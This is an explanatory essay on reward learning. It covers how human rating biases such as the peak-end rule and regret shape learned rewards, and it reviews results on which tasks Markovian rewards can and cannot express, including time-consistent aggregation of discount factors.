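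Kahneman's team describe an earlier experiment that is closer to reward modelling, because people judged somebody else's experience. Participants saw series of discomfort ratings, supposedly given every five minutes by a person exposed to something like loud drilling. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort.

Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in patients who reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The pain at the worst and final moments predicted how patients rated the procedure afterwards, while its length, which ranged from a few minutes to more than an hour, made no significant difference.

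Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, so that the procedure ended less painfully. This lowered pain at the end from 2.5 to 1.7 on a ten-point scale, and remembered discomfort from 4.9 to 4.4. Over about five years, 53% of these patients returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for medical history and findings, the team estimated that the gentler ending raised the odds of returning by 41% (confidence interval 2% to 96%).

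### How far the rule holds

The same trial also gives a reason for caution, because remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). It barely correlated with duration (0.10). In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results from the literature and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and later ratings, so that score explains about a third of the variation. Duration had almost no effect, but the average of all moments predicted ratings about as well as the peak and end did.

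The evidence for duration neglect is stronger than the evidence that peaks and endings have a special role. A plain average ignores duration too, and it also scores the longer series of discomfort ratings as less unpleasant, at 4.75 against 5. The peak-end rule gives a wider gap, 6 against 8, which better fits the large difference in people's judgements.

Ignoring duration is sometimes reasonable. In their *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) agree that the worst moment is a reasonable answer to "how painful was your colonoscopy?" They also agree that people often ignore duration when they judge holidays, but not when they judge commutes or labour pain. And they agree that people consider duration when a choice makes it explicit, as between five days on a cruise in first class and two weeks in tourist class.

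Ariely and Loewenstein think it usually makes sense to remember quality and duration separately, because people can combine them when they plan the next trip. But Kahneman expects remembered quality to dominate the choice unless something draws attention to duration. A planning agent that treats star ratings as returns lets quality dominate in this way, even if its customers don't. If a customer gives a weekend five stars and a fortnight four, the agent will choose the weekend, though the customer may still prefer the fortnight.

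### Two holidays

Suppose a customer's enjoyment of each day could be measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Holiday | Daily enjoyment | Sum | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking tour | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 34 | 6.5 |
| Festival trip | 3, 3, 9, 3, 8 | 26 | 8.5 |

The walking tour is better by the sum, and the festival trip is better by the peak-end rule. Agents trained on the two measures also plan differently. Suppose every day of a five-day trip starts at 4 and the agent can buy five treats. The first treat on any day adds 2 points, and each further treat on the same day adds 1. To maximise the sum, the agent buys one treat per day, so every day scores 6 and the total is 30. To maximise the peak-end score, it saves all five for the last day. That day scores 10 and is both the peak and the end, but the other four days stay at 4, so the total falls to 26.

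The agents also choose trips of different lengths. An extra day worth 6 at the end of the festival trip raises the sum to 32 but lowers the peak-end score to 7.5. An agent trained on the peak-end score therefore leaves that day out, and would replace the whole trip with one excellent day.

A reward model with memory can represent the peak-end score exactly. If eₜ is the enjoyment on day t and Mₜ is the highest enjoyment so far, the reward for each day is

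rₜ = ½(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) + ½(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

with M₀ and e₀ set to 0. For the festival trip, the rewards are 3, 0, 6, −3 and 2.5, which add up to 8.5. The customer enjoyed days one, two and four equally, but their rewards are 3, 0 and −3 because different days came before them. The memory needs only the highest score so far and the previous day's score, which an LSTM like the one Early's team used could learn to store.

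### The experience or the memory

Experienced utility is the total of how good each moment feels at the time, while remembered utility is how good the whole experience seems afterwards. Whoever builds the planner has to decide which of the two the agent should maximize.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use a series of painful daily injections to explain the case for adding up moments. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections, total suffering is a sum, and more pain must always make it worse. Kahneman's team therefore call choosing the long cold-water trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had just spent 60 seconds in the water would choose another 30 seconds of milder pain over a dry towel. They also expect few patients to agree to extra pain only to improve a later memory. Similarly, a customer might object on learning that the planner had kept four days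 dull for the sake of the fifth.

On the other hand, the students who chose the long trial had tried both, and people usually trust a choice based on experience more than one based on a description. Memories also have effects of their own. A better memory of a colonoscopy could prevent a cancer if it brings the patient back for the next one, and people may remember a week or two of holiday for decades. Ariely and colleagues add that the most important feature of an experience may be what gave it meaning, such as a marriage proposal, which neither the sum of daily enjoyment nor the peak-end score necessarily captures.

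Kahneman's team doubt that there is a simple answer to which preference should prevail. The case for the sum seems strongest for pain, where the students named no benefit that justified the extra half minute. It is weaker for holidays, because people often travel partly for the memories. Daily Philosophy's *The Memories of Our Experiences* describes the conflict as one between an experiencing self, who suffers, and a remembering self, who decides. Star ratings come only from the remembering self, so training an agent to maximise them favours that self's preference by default.

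Early and colleagues leave the ethical question to others, but argue that the reward model should include the bias either way. An agent that maximises ratings needs to predict them accurately, and one that maximises experience needs a model of how ratings distort it. A reward model that ignores the bias can fail at both. For example, if most trips end with a farewell dinner, a memoryless model may attribute the last day's extra influence to the dinner, and the agent may then book a farewell dinner every night.

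Modelling the bias is not enough to recover what customers experienced. A trip with daily scores of 8, 8, 9, 8 and 8 has the same peak-end score as the festival trip, although its sum is 41 instead of 26. If customers followed the rule exactly, they would rate both trips the same. Real ratings also reflect the average somewhat, so they contain some information about the difference. But a planner meant to maximise experience would do better to ask some customers for a score each day, as the colonoscopy patients reported their pain each minute.

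### Recency and mood

Early and colleagues mention work by Lee and co-authors that models evaluators with a simpler bias, in which recently viewed steps count for more. If each day counts half as much as the day after it, the walking tour scores 12.6 and the festival trip 12.3, so the bias nearly reverses their order. This distortion is easier to undo than the peak-end rule because every day still affects the rating. If the weights are known, a model could estimate what each kind of day is worth from enough ratings of varied trips.

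Another model, by Basu and co-authors, gives the evaluator a psychological mode that can change from one question to the next. Early's network could not represent this, because its memory resets for each trajectory. It can learn that a missed train spoils the customer's view of the following day, but it can't carry a bad mood from one rating to the next. If the mood comes from something outside the trajectories, such as a bad day at work, even a network with memory spanning several ratings could only estimate it from the ratings.

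### Judging a clip by where it leads

People may also judge a clip by something outside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car races towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash avoids it with only a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward during the clips, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, but Knox's team expect most people to prefer the second.

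They propose that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available:

regret = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V* and Q* are the values of a state and of an action in it, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The Bradley–Terry formula then favours the clip with less regret. If nothing in the environment is random, the sum simplifies to

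regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so V*(start) is −5. A clip of two steps towards the goal leaves the agent three steps away, with a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip of two steps in the wrong direction leaves it seven steps away, with a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but a judge who compares them by regret prefers the one that moves towards the goal.

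Labels like these can look history-dependent even when the reward is not. In this example, the reward is −1 for every step, but clips with equal totals receive different labels, so a researcher might conclude that the judges were using memory. Regret could explain some of the disagreements that Kim's team found between people and scripted teachers.

A memoryless model can fit regret labels if its input includes the agent's position, because regret is itself a sum over single steps. But the model then learns the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, instead of the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes this mistake. As with the process rewards for language models, an agent that maximises exact advantages still learns the best policy. But the advantages can become wrong when the environment changes, as they do along the old route if a road closes,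 even though a penalty of one point per step is still correct.

### Evidence for regret

Knox's team tested their account with 50 online workers and a simulated delivery van. The workers first learned the rewards as amounts of money, including plus 50 dollars for reaching the destination and minus 50 for hitting a sheep. They then gave 1,812 preferences between short clips. Given the true rewards, the regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57 (lower is better), compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement was modest, but where the clips started and ended clearly mattered. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

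With smaller training sets, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the other model. With the largest sets, rewards learned under either model always did.

Regret labels can also contain information that outcome labels lack. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win 11 points or lose 10, and the alternative is a safe 0. A judge who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, and would do the same if the prize were 9, which would make the gamble a bad choice. A judge who follows regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited regret labels always determine the best policies, while labels based on summed reward sometimes do not.

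Judging by regret requires recognising good decisions, which is harder for someone who doesn't know the task well. Regret also can't explain the cold-water result, because it ranks two trajectories exactly as summed reward does when they start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The regret account matters most for short clips that stop mid-task, while the peak-end rule concerns memories of whole episodes.

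### Telling the accounts apart

Suitable pairs of clips can separate these explanations. The table shows which clip each account favours.

| Pair of clips | Summed reward | Regret | Where it leads | Peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal step costs, towards or away from the goal | tie | towards | towards | tie |
| The same two round trips in opposite orders | tie | tie | tie | better trip last |
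| A bad gamble that wins or a good one that loses | win | good gamble | win | win |

A consistent preference between the round trips would show that order matters, but not why. The judge might remember the end best, or might really want the trips done in that order. Collecting scores during the clips would help distinguish these explanations, as would asking again with both orders written out side by side. The preference should weaken in the side-by-side comparison if it came from a memory bias, but not if the judge really cares about the order.

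Telling regret apart from "where it leads" requires gambles, because without chance the two are the same quantity. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, separated them by adding tunnels that moved the van to a random place. They asked one group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and another "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which they hoped would draw attention to where the path led. Neither question shifted answers significantly towards the account it was meant to favour, and the second shifted them significantly towards regret. With ten people per group, this is weak evidence about which account describes people better.

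The team's other experiments, which involved no chance, show how much the labels depend on the procedure. People who received no special instructions tended to follow regret more closely than summed reward. But when the screen showed each clip's summed reward or regret, people's choices moved towards whichever number they saw, even though they weren't told to use it. Training people to calculate either quantity had a similar effect. On a new task, only the training in summed reward still had a significant effect, perhaps because calculating regret had tired people. Just asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward.

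Designers can therefore choose a question to suit their model, as well as adapting the model to people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting answers to different questions, since each can provide information that another lacks. Judgements of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while judgements of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A holiday planner could likewise ask customers how each day felt, how they remember the trip and whether they would choose the same plan again.

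## Tasks that no Markovian reward can specify

Abel and colleagues give "always move in the same direction" as a simple example of a task that no Markovian reward can convey to a robot on a grid when the state is just the robot's position. The robot may go up, down, left or right, as long as it never changes direction, and it keeps pushing when it reaches a wall.

Suppose the robot can start in any square, and some reward makes all four acceptable policies optimal. Because "always right" is optimal from every square, moving right is an optimal action in every square. The same is true of moving up, left and down. All four actions are therefore equally good in every square, so a robot that zigzags gets as much reward as one that goes straight.

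The proof works only if the robot's position doesn't reveal which way it has been moving. If the robot always starts in the middle of the grid and never slips, a reward of 1 for each move outwards along the starting row or column, and 0 for any other move, does produce straight lines. A robot three squares to the right of the start must have come from the left. With random starts, the same square can lie on a horizontal path or a vertical one, so the position no longer shows the robot's direction.

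### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Researchers now call this the reward hypothesis. If it is true, we can specify any task by choosing the right numbers. Abel's team tested the hypothesis for Markovian rewards, which are standard in reinforcement learning.

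They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who only maximises reward. Alice can define her task in three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward must make every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse.
- **An ordering of policies.** In a grid with a goal and a fire, Alice can rank standing still above walking into the fire, although neither reaches the goal.
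- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else at least a subgoal in under twenty.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that, for each of these definitions, there is a task and an environment in which no Markovian reward expresses the task. One small example proves all three cases.

### Two rooms, two buttons

An agent visits a left room and then a right room. Each room has a red and a green button, and the agent must press one of them. The task is to press buttons of different colours in the two rooms. Let the rewards be a for red and b for green in the left room, and c for red and d for green in the right room.

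| Left, then right | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green | yes | a + d |
| Green, red | yes | b + c |
| Red, red | no | a + c |
| Green, green | no | b + d |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with a return of M each. The unacceptable policies' returns then add up to 2M, and since neither can exceed M, both equal M and all four policies are optimal.

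Discounting multiplies c and d by the same factor, so it doesn't change the result. Abel and colleagues show that no Markovian reward can express the task, whatever the discount factor and however the agent's actions move it between the rooms. The key-and-treasure rule failed in the same way, because its two inequalities added up to 0 > 0. If an evaluator scores the acceptable trajectories 1 and the others 0, a Markovian reward fitted by least squares predicts 0.5 for all four, so an agent trained on it has no reason to prefer any of them.

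Alice could avoid the problem by choosing for Bob. A reward of 1 for each red press on the left and each green press on the right makes that one policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every policy that always takes the same action in the same state has a Markovian reward that does this. On the grid, she could reward only moves to the right.

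But Alice may not know which direction will turn out to be blocked or difficult, and may want Bob to find out. In reward learning, nobody makes that choice, because evaluators approve of every acceptable behaviour they see. Skalse and Abate add that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so a reward should also rank the imperfect policies those agents will probably learn. They therefore define a task as an ordering of all policies.

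### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

The linear program that checks whether any Markovian reward fits a set of comparisons can do the same for policies, if the environment is small and its dynamics are known. Abel's team first compute how often a policy π takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The policy's value is then Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a), which is linear in the unknown rewards. For example, if the agent alternates between the two rooms forever and γ is 0.9, it presses its left button a discounted 5.26 times and its right button 4.74 times, so "red, green" has value 5.26a + 4.74d.

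The program requires all acceptable policies to have equal value and each unacceptable policy to have a value at least ε lower, where ε must again be positive. For the two buttons, adding the inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, which is impossible for positive ε, so the program reports failure.

With ten states and four actions there are more than a million policies, and a larger problem would have far too many to list. Each policy has only thirty neighbours, meaning policies that differ from it in a single state, and the program needs to check only the unacceptable neighbours of acceptable policies. This is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state, so a chain of improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one. The chain can enter the acceptable set only from one of the neighbours checked. If the acceptable policies have higher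 value than those neighbours, they also have higher value than every policy earlier in the chain.

The method is efficient only if rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem that restricts rewards to a finite set, such as 0 and 1, is NP-hard. No efficient method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

Whether a reward can specify a task also depends on the environments in which the agent will act. The program can combine the constraints from several environments and search for one reward that fits them all, but such a reward may not exist. The team give an example with two environments. In the first, action 1 keeps the agent in place and action 2 moves it, and in the second these effects are swapped. If rewards can depend only on the state, each environment has a suitable reward for the same task, but no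 single reward works in both.

### How often do random tasks fail?

Abel's team then ran the program on random tasks, each defined by a set of acceptable policies in a small environment. There were usually four states, three actions and two acceptable policies. The team varied six things in turn, including the number of states, the discount factor and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another, and drew 200 tasks for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markovian reward.

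The clearest trend was that the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became more different. This happens because, as in the two-button example, if two optimal policies differ in two states that the agent visits, a policy that follows one of them in the first state and the other in the second must also be optimal. With four states and three actions, two different policies chosen at random differ in more than one state 90% of the time, so unwanted mixtures are the norm.

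The team also tried a looser standard, under which acceptable policies could differ in value as long as each beat every unacceptable one. Suppose everything is acceptable except pressing green twice. A reward of 1 for each red press gives "green, green" a return of 0, while the other three policies return 1 or 2. No Markovian reward can give those three the same return and "green, green" a lower one. The looser standard therefore made more tasks expressible, but a task that requires pressing two different colours still can't be expressed.

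These experiments show that failures aren't confined to carefully built examples. They don't measure how often Markovian rewards fail to specify people's instructions, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random. Some ordinary instructions have a single best policy, while "keep going the same way" allows four policies that differ in every square.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

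Skalse and Abate study three kinds of task that people have practical reasons to set.

In a multi-objective task, the agent receives several rewards, and a rule combines their expected totals J₁, J₂ and so on into a ranking of policies. The rule might rank policies by their worst total, maximise one total while keeping another above a threshold, or use the second total only to break ties in the first. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum does:

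R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + …

None of the three rules passes this test, except in trivial cases, such as when one total is always the lowest. The theorem assumes that all objectives share a discount factor. If their discount factors differ, even a plain sum of objectives can require memory.

A risk-sensitive agent might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a utility function that rises more and more slowly. If a return of 1 has utility 1 and a return of 2 has utility 1.5, the second point adds only 0.5, but a per-step reward can't depend on whether a point is the first or the second. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, two Markovian rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories the same way must have returns that differ only in scale and by a constant. No Markovian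 reward can therefore have a return that equals one of the standard risk-averse utilities of the original return.

Modal tasks, a class that Skalse and Abate introduce, concern what the agent could do. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, but it must never enter a state from which it can't. In a known environment, a designer can work out which states those are and penalise them. Skalse and Abate consider this a poor solution, since reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody has mapped in advance. They also prove that if a task really depends on what is possible, no single reward works for it in every environment.

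### What memory can fix

A reward with unlimited memory can give every trajectory whatever score the designer likes. If u is the desired score of a history, each step's reward is the change in that score:

rₜ = u(history up to t) − u(history up to t − 1)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the score of the whole trajectory. A history-dependent reward can therefore express any task in which each trajectory has its own score and a policy's value is its average score.

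The grid instruction passes this test. The reward needs a memory that stores the previous direction, and can then be 1 for each step that repeats it. For the two buttons, the memory stores the first colour. Risk aversion of the kind above also passes if the memory stores the running total, because the reward can then be 1 for the first point and 0.5 for the second.

Whether a reward can express a multi-objective rule depends on what people mean by the rule. Suppose a robot makes eight coffee deliveries a day to two floors, and its score is the number of deliveries to the floor that gets fewer. If each day has its own score, a reward with memory can give 1 whenever the robot delivers to the floor that has received fewer so far that day. Four deliveries to each floor then earn 4, and eight to the same floor earn 0.

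The rule that Skalse and Abate study compares averages over many days instead. A robot that tosses a coin each morning and serves only the chosen floor averages four deliveries to each floor, so its score is 4. A robot that always serves upstairs scores 0, as does one that always serves downstairs. No reward can reproduce this ranking, even one that depends on the full history, because the expected reward of a coin toss between two plans always lies between the expected rewards of the plans.

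The same argument rules out any task that makes a random mixture of policies better than every policy in it. For example, a security robot should vary its route unpredictably. But if it has two routes and a coin toss between them maximises expected reward, always taking the first route must earn just as much. Making the reward depend on earlier nights doesn't solve this, since the robot could repeat a fixed schedule that only looks irregular, and a burglar could learn it.

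A Markovian reward may also be unable to express a penalty for variance. Suppose one action always earns 0, another always earns 1, and a policy's score is its mean return minus twice the variance. Always choosing the first action scores 0, and always choosing the second scores 1. A policy that chooses the second action a quarter of the time scores 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125, which is lower than both.

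Markovian rewards cannot specify modal tasks either, but for a different reason. Suppose a robot is told to always keep a way back, and two buildings differ only in whether a certain door locks behind it. The robot goes through the door and never tries to return. Its history of positions and actions is the same in both buildings, so any reward computed from that history is also the same, but the robot broke the instruction only in the building where the door locks.

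| Task | How to express it |
|---|---|
| Keep the same direction | remember the previous direction |
| Press two different colours | remember the first colour |
| Value each extra point less | remember the running total |
| Serve both floors equally each day | remember the difference in deliveries |
| Serve both floors equally on average | no reward: depends on the mix of outcomes |
| Be unpredictable, or avoid variance | no reward in general: depends on the spread of outcomes |
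| Stay able to return | no reward for all environments: depends on what was possible |

One of Abel's examples belongs with the last row. In it, the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Any reward gives the same return to a policy that differs only in that state, because the two never behave differently. For example, a designer might want a robot to stop if a child runs in front of it, even if no child ever does. The designer can change the training rather than the reward, so that this situation sometimes occurs.

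The regret model of human judgement from the previous section is also modal, because regret compares the agent's choice with the best one available. Given Skalse and Abate's theorem, we would therefore expect the errors that a reward model fitted to regret can make when a road closes.

### Enlarging the state

One objection to these examples is that the problem lies in a poor description of the state rather than in the reward. If the state includes the robot's previous direction, the grid instruction becomes Markovian. A grid of 100 squares then has 500 combined states, because each square is paired with one of four previous directions or "not yet moved".

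*Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) developed this reply for tasks like the two buttons. Its solution adds the state of a finite-state machine to the agent's state, much as with a reward machine.

Extending the state makes the hypothesis hold for the first four rows of the table, but also makes it less informative. Any scoring of trajectories is Markovian if enough is added to the state, so the hard part becomes choosing what to record rather than choosing rewards. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, by De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, describes the extended state as the product of "careful engineering". If no engineer knows what to record, the learner has to find out from feedback, with the difficulties that earlier sections described.

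A larger state doesn't help with the spread of outcomes, because no single trajectory contains that spread. It can help with modal tasks when the missing fact can be observed. For example, if the robot's camera shows that a door has no handle on the other side, a reward model could learn to penalise going through such doors, and might also do so in a new building. It would still fail to penalise entering a dead end that looked like any other corridor.

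### Accepting the axioms

A second reply is to state exactly which goals the hypothesis covers and argue that the rest are unreasonable. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, supply the exact statement. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where each lottery gives probabilities to different histories, and they prove that a Markovian reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

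1. **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
4. **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
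5. **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The discount factor in the fifth axiom may vary from step to step. The proof also has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

The first four axioms are the classic conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for maximising expected utility. As Bowling and colleagues point out, they are already enough for a history-dependent reward, by the formula for rₜ above. The fifth is what removes the need for memory. The two-button task violates it. After red, green is better than red by one point, and after green it is worse by one point. If u(green) − u(red) is the difference between the presses on their own, the axiom requires

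γ(red) × [u(green) − u(red)] = 1 and γ(green) × [u(green) − u(red)] = −1

Both factors are at least zero, so the two equations can't hold together.

The axioms therefore divide tasks in nearly the same way as the table. A reward with memory can express a goal that violates only the fifth axiom, but no reward can express a goal that violates any of the first four. The axioms don't apply to modal tasks, because these aren't preferences between histories.

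Violating the fifth axiom doesn't seem irrational. Someone who wants coffee only when they have asked for it violates the axiom, unless the history includes a record of the request. Bowling et al. don't require the axiom to hold for the agent's own observations. They allow a designer to observe more than the agent does, and the designer's observations can include the state of a finite-state machine.

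A limit on average damage can violate independence, which requires that mixing a worse option into a better one never improves it. Suppose a taxi's fast trips earn 10 and cause one scratch, while its slow trips earn 2 and cause none. Its owner wants the highest earnings with at most half a scratch per trip on average. Always driving fast breaks the limit, so it ranks below always driving slowly. But choosing between fast and slow by coin toss meets the limit and earns 6 on average, so it ranks above always driving slowly.

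Bowling and colleagues object that such goals make the right choice depend on things that never happened. If the coin has come up tails, whether the taxi may now drive fast depends on what it would have done after heads. If tails had been certain from the start, driving fast would have been forbidden.

This is a good objection when there is only one trip. Over a year of trips, the other outcomes do happen, and the owner may care about the total number of scratches. The history should then cover the whole year, and a reward that counts scratches can enforce the limit. The security robot example is harder to dismiss, since a burglar responds to the robot's policy as well as to the route it takes on a given night. This gives the owner a good reason to prefer a coin toss to either route.

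Completeness is also open to doubt, because it lets a person be indifferent between two options but doesn't let them have no view. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means encoding only goals whose values can always be compared and measured on a common scale. Christiano's team discarded the pairs of clips that people called incomparable, but the learned reward still gave both clips a number, and so ranked them.

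A learning agent can still pursue a goal that breaks the axioms. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for many such tasks and sketch a more general one that estimates each expected total separately, combines the estimates by any smooth rule, and adjusts the policy in the direction that improves the result. But learning such a rule from people would require a different kind of question. An evaluator can show a preference for variety by comparing one month of patrols with another, but not by comparing two single patrols.

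### Writing the task as a formula

Temporal logic offers a way to state a task without choosing any numbers. It adds words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "since", to ordinary logic. The grid instruction becomes

always(right) or always(up) or always(left) or always(down)

Gaon and Brafman mention a robot that should serve food only if it has washed its hands and done nothing since to make them dirty. With a "since" operator, the condition for a reward is

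serve and (not dirtied since washed)

A program can translate formulas like these into finite-state machines that track the relevant history. Like the algorithm of Bacchus and colleagues, it determines what to track from the formula alone.

Formulas are easier to check than a table of rewards, and they make explicit which reading of an instruction is meant, as with Menghi's "visit the kitchen and the office". But a formula is either true or false, so a robot that turns once in a thousand steps fails as completely as one that zigzags throughout. To express that one failure is worse than another, the designer has to assign numbers to several formulas, which brings back the problem of choosing rewards. Someone must also define the basic events, such as "dirtied". *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) tries to remove this requirement for reward machines by searching recorded states, actions and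 rewards for the smallest patterns that explain why rewards differ.

The kind of logic determines which tasks a designer can write. Linear temporal logic describes what happens along a single trajectory, so it covers the same ground as a yes-or-no reward with a finite memory and can't state a modal task. Skalse and Abate note that computation tree logic, which describes the branching futures open to an agent, can state many of them. The instruction about returning takes one line:

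on every path, always: on some path, eventually: start

This is true of the building where the door stays open and false of the one where the robot can walk through the locking door. But checking it requires a map of the possible moves, which the agent must have or learn. Neither logic can require the robot's routes to be unpredictable, because that depends on how likely each route is, and the formulas contain no probabilities.

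## Combining goals that discount the future differently

An agent that serves two people may need memory even if each person's reward is Markovian. Suppose a household robot works for Alice, whose discount factor is 0.9, and Bob, whose discount factor is 0.5. A benefit three steps away keeps 0.729 of its value for Alice and 0.125 for Bob. The robot gives both people equal weight at the start and adds up their discounted benefits.

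At step 3, the robot can either do something worth 10 points to each of them or wait until step 4 and do something worth 14 points to each.

| When the robot compares the options | 10 at step 3 | 14 at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| At step 0 | 8.54 | 10.06 |
| At step 3, starting again with equal weights | 20 | 19.6 |
| At step 3, with weights 0.729 and 0.125 | 8.54 | 10.06 |

At step 0 the robot plans to wait. If it goes back to equal weights at step 3, it abandons its plan and takes the 10 points, even though Alice still prefers waiting and Bob still doesn't. To keep the plan, the robot has to remember how far the weights have moved. Economists call an agent time consistent if it still wants to carry out its earlier plan when the time comes. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a similar reversal in a couple they name Constantine and Patience.

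Restarting can do far more harm than one bad choice. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent with two aims, work and play. Each day it either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Total discounted value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
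| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day, it compares the same plans with the same weights, so it plays again. It never starts work, which is the worst plan in the table.

No Markovian reward leads to the best plan here. Every day looks the same, so there is only one state. A Markovian reward always has an optimal policy that takes the same action every time in a given state, which here means always playing or always working. To play exactly once, the agent has to remember that it has already played.

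### Four axioms that conflict

Pitis proves that the problem is general. The proof assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the first two of these axioms, and asks whether the agent's combined preferences can satisfy all four:

1. **Rational choice:** preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions described in the previous section.
2. **Dynamic consistency:** today's ranking of plans for tomorrow onwards is the same as tomorrow's ranking.
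3. **Pareto indifference:** if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.
4. **Technical conditions:** the method works for any set of individual preferences, and each person's preferences can make a difference.

The first and third axioms imply, by a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955, that the agent's value for a plan is a weighted sum of the people's values, plus a constant. The first and second axioms imply that a plan's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

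Now take two plans for tomorrow onwards that Bob finds equally good, and suppose that tomorrow Alice will value one of them D points more than the other. If Alice's weight is w, there are two ways to work out how much better that plan is for the agent today:

- Discount first, then combine. The difference is worth 0.9D to Alice today, so it is worth w × 0.9D to the agent.
- Combine first, then discount. The difference will be worth w × D to the agent tomorrow, so it is worth γ × w × D today, where γ is the agent's own discount factor.

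The answers agree only if γ is 0.9. Applying the same argument to two plans that differ only for Bob shows that γ must be 0.5. γ cannot have both values, so the four axioms conflict whenever discount factors differ.

The argument uses the same weight w today and tomorrow, whatever has happened in between. Pitis removes the conflict by letting the weights depend on history:

new weight = old weight × that person's discount factor

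In the work-and-play example, both weights start at 1 and fall to 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play on the second day. Only their ratio affects the agent's choices, so the agent can divide both by its own discount factor at every step. If that factor is 0.9, the reward for work stays at 0.3, while the reward for play falls from 0.5 on the first day to 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. The agent therefore plays on the first day and works after that, which is the best plan. Pitis leaves open how to choose the agent's own discount factor, and treats this as an ethical question that can't be settled by picking a convenient value.

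### How much the agent must remember

The agent doesn't need to store its whole history. Pitis adds one number per person to the state, which tracks how that person's weight has changed. If the discount factors are constant, a clock is enough. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, prove that a weighted sum of such people's preferences is time consistent only if person i's share of the weight at time t is

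wᵢγᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼγⱼᵗ

Here wᵢ is person i's starting weight and γᵢ is their discount factor. Alice's share is 50% at the start, 85% after three steps and 99.7% after ten.

Pitis's theorem allows discount factors to depend on events, in which case a clock is not enough to determine the weights. For example, if Bob became more impatient whenever he was ill, the robot would have to update the weight on his goal as it went along.

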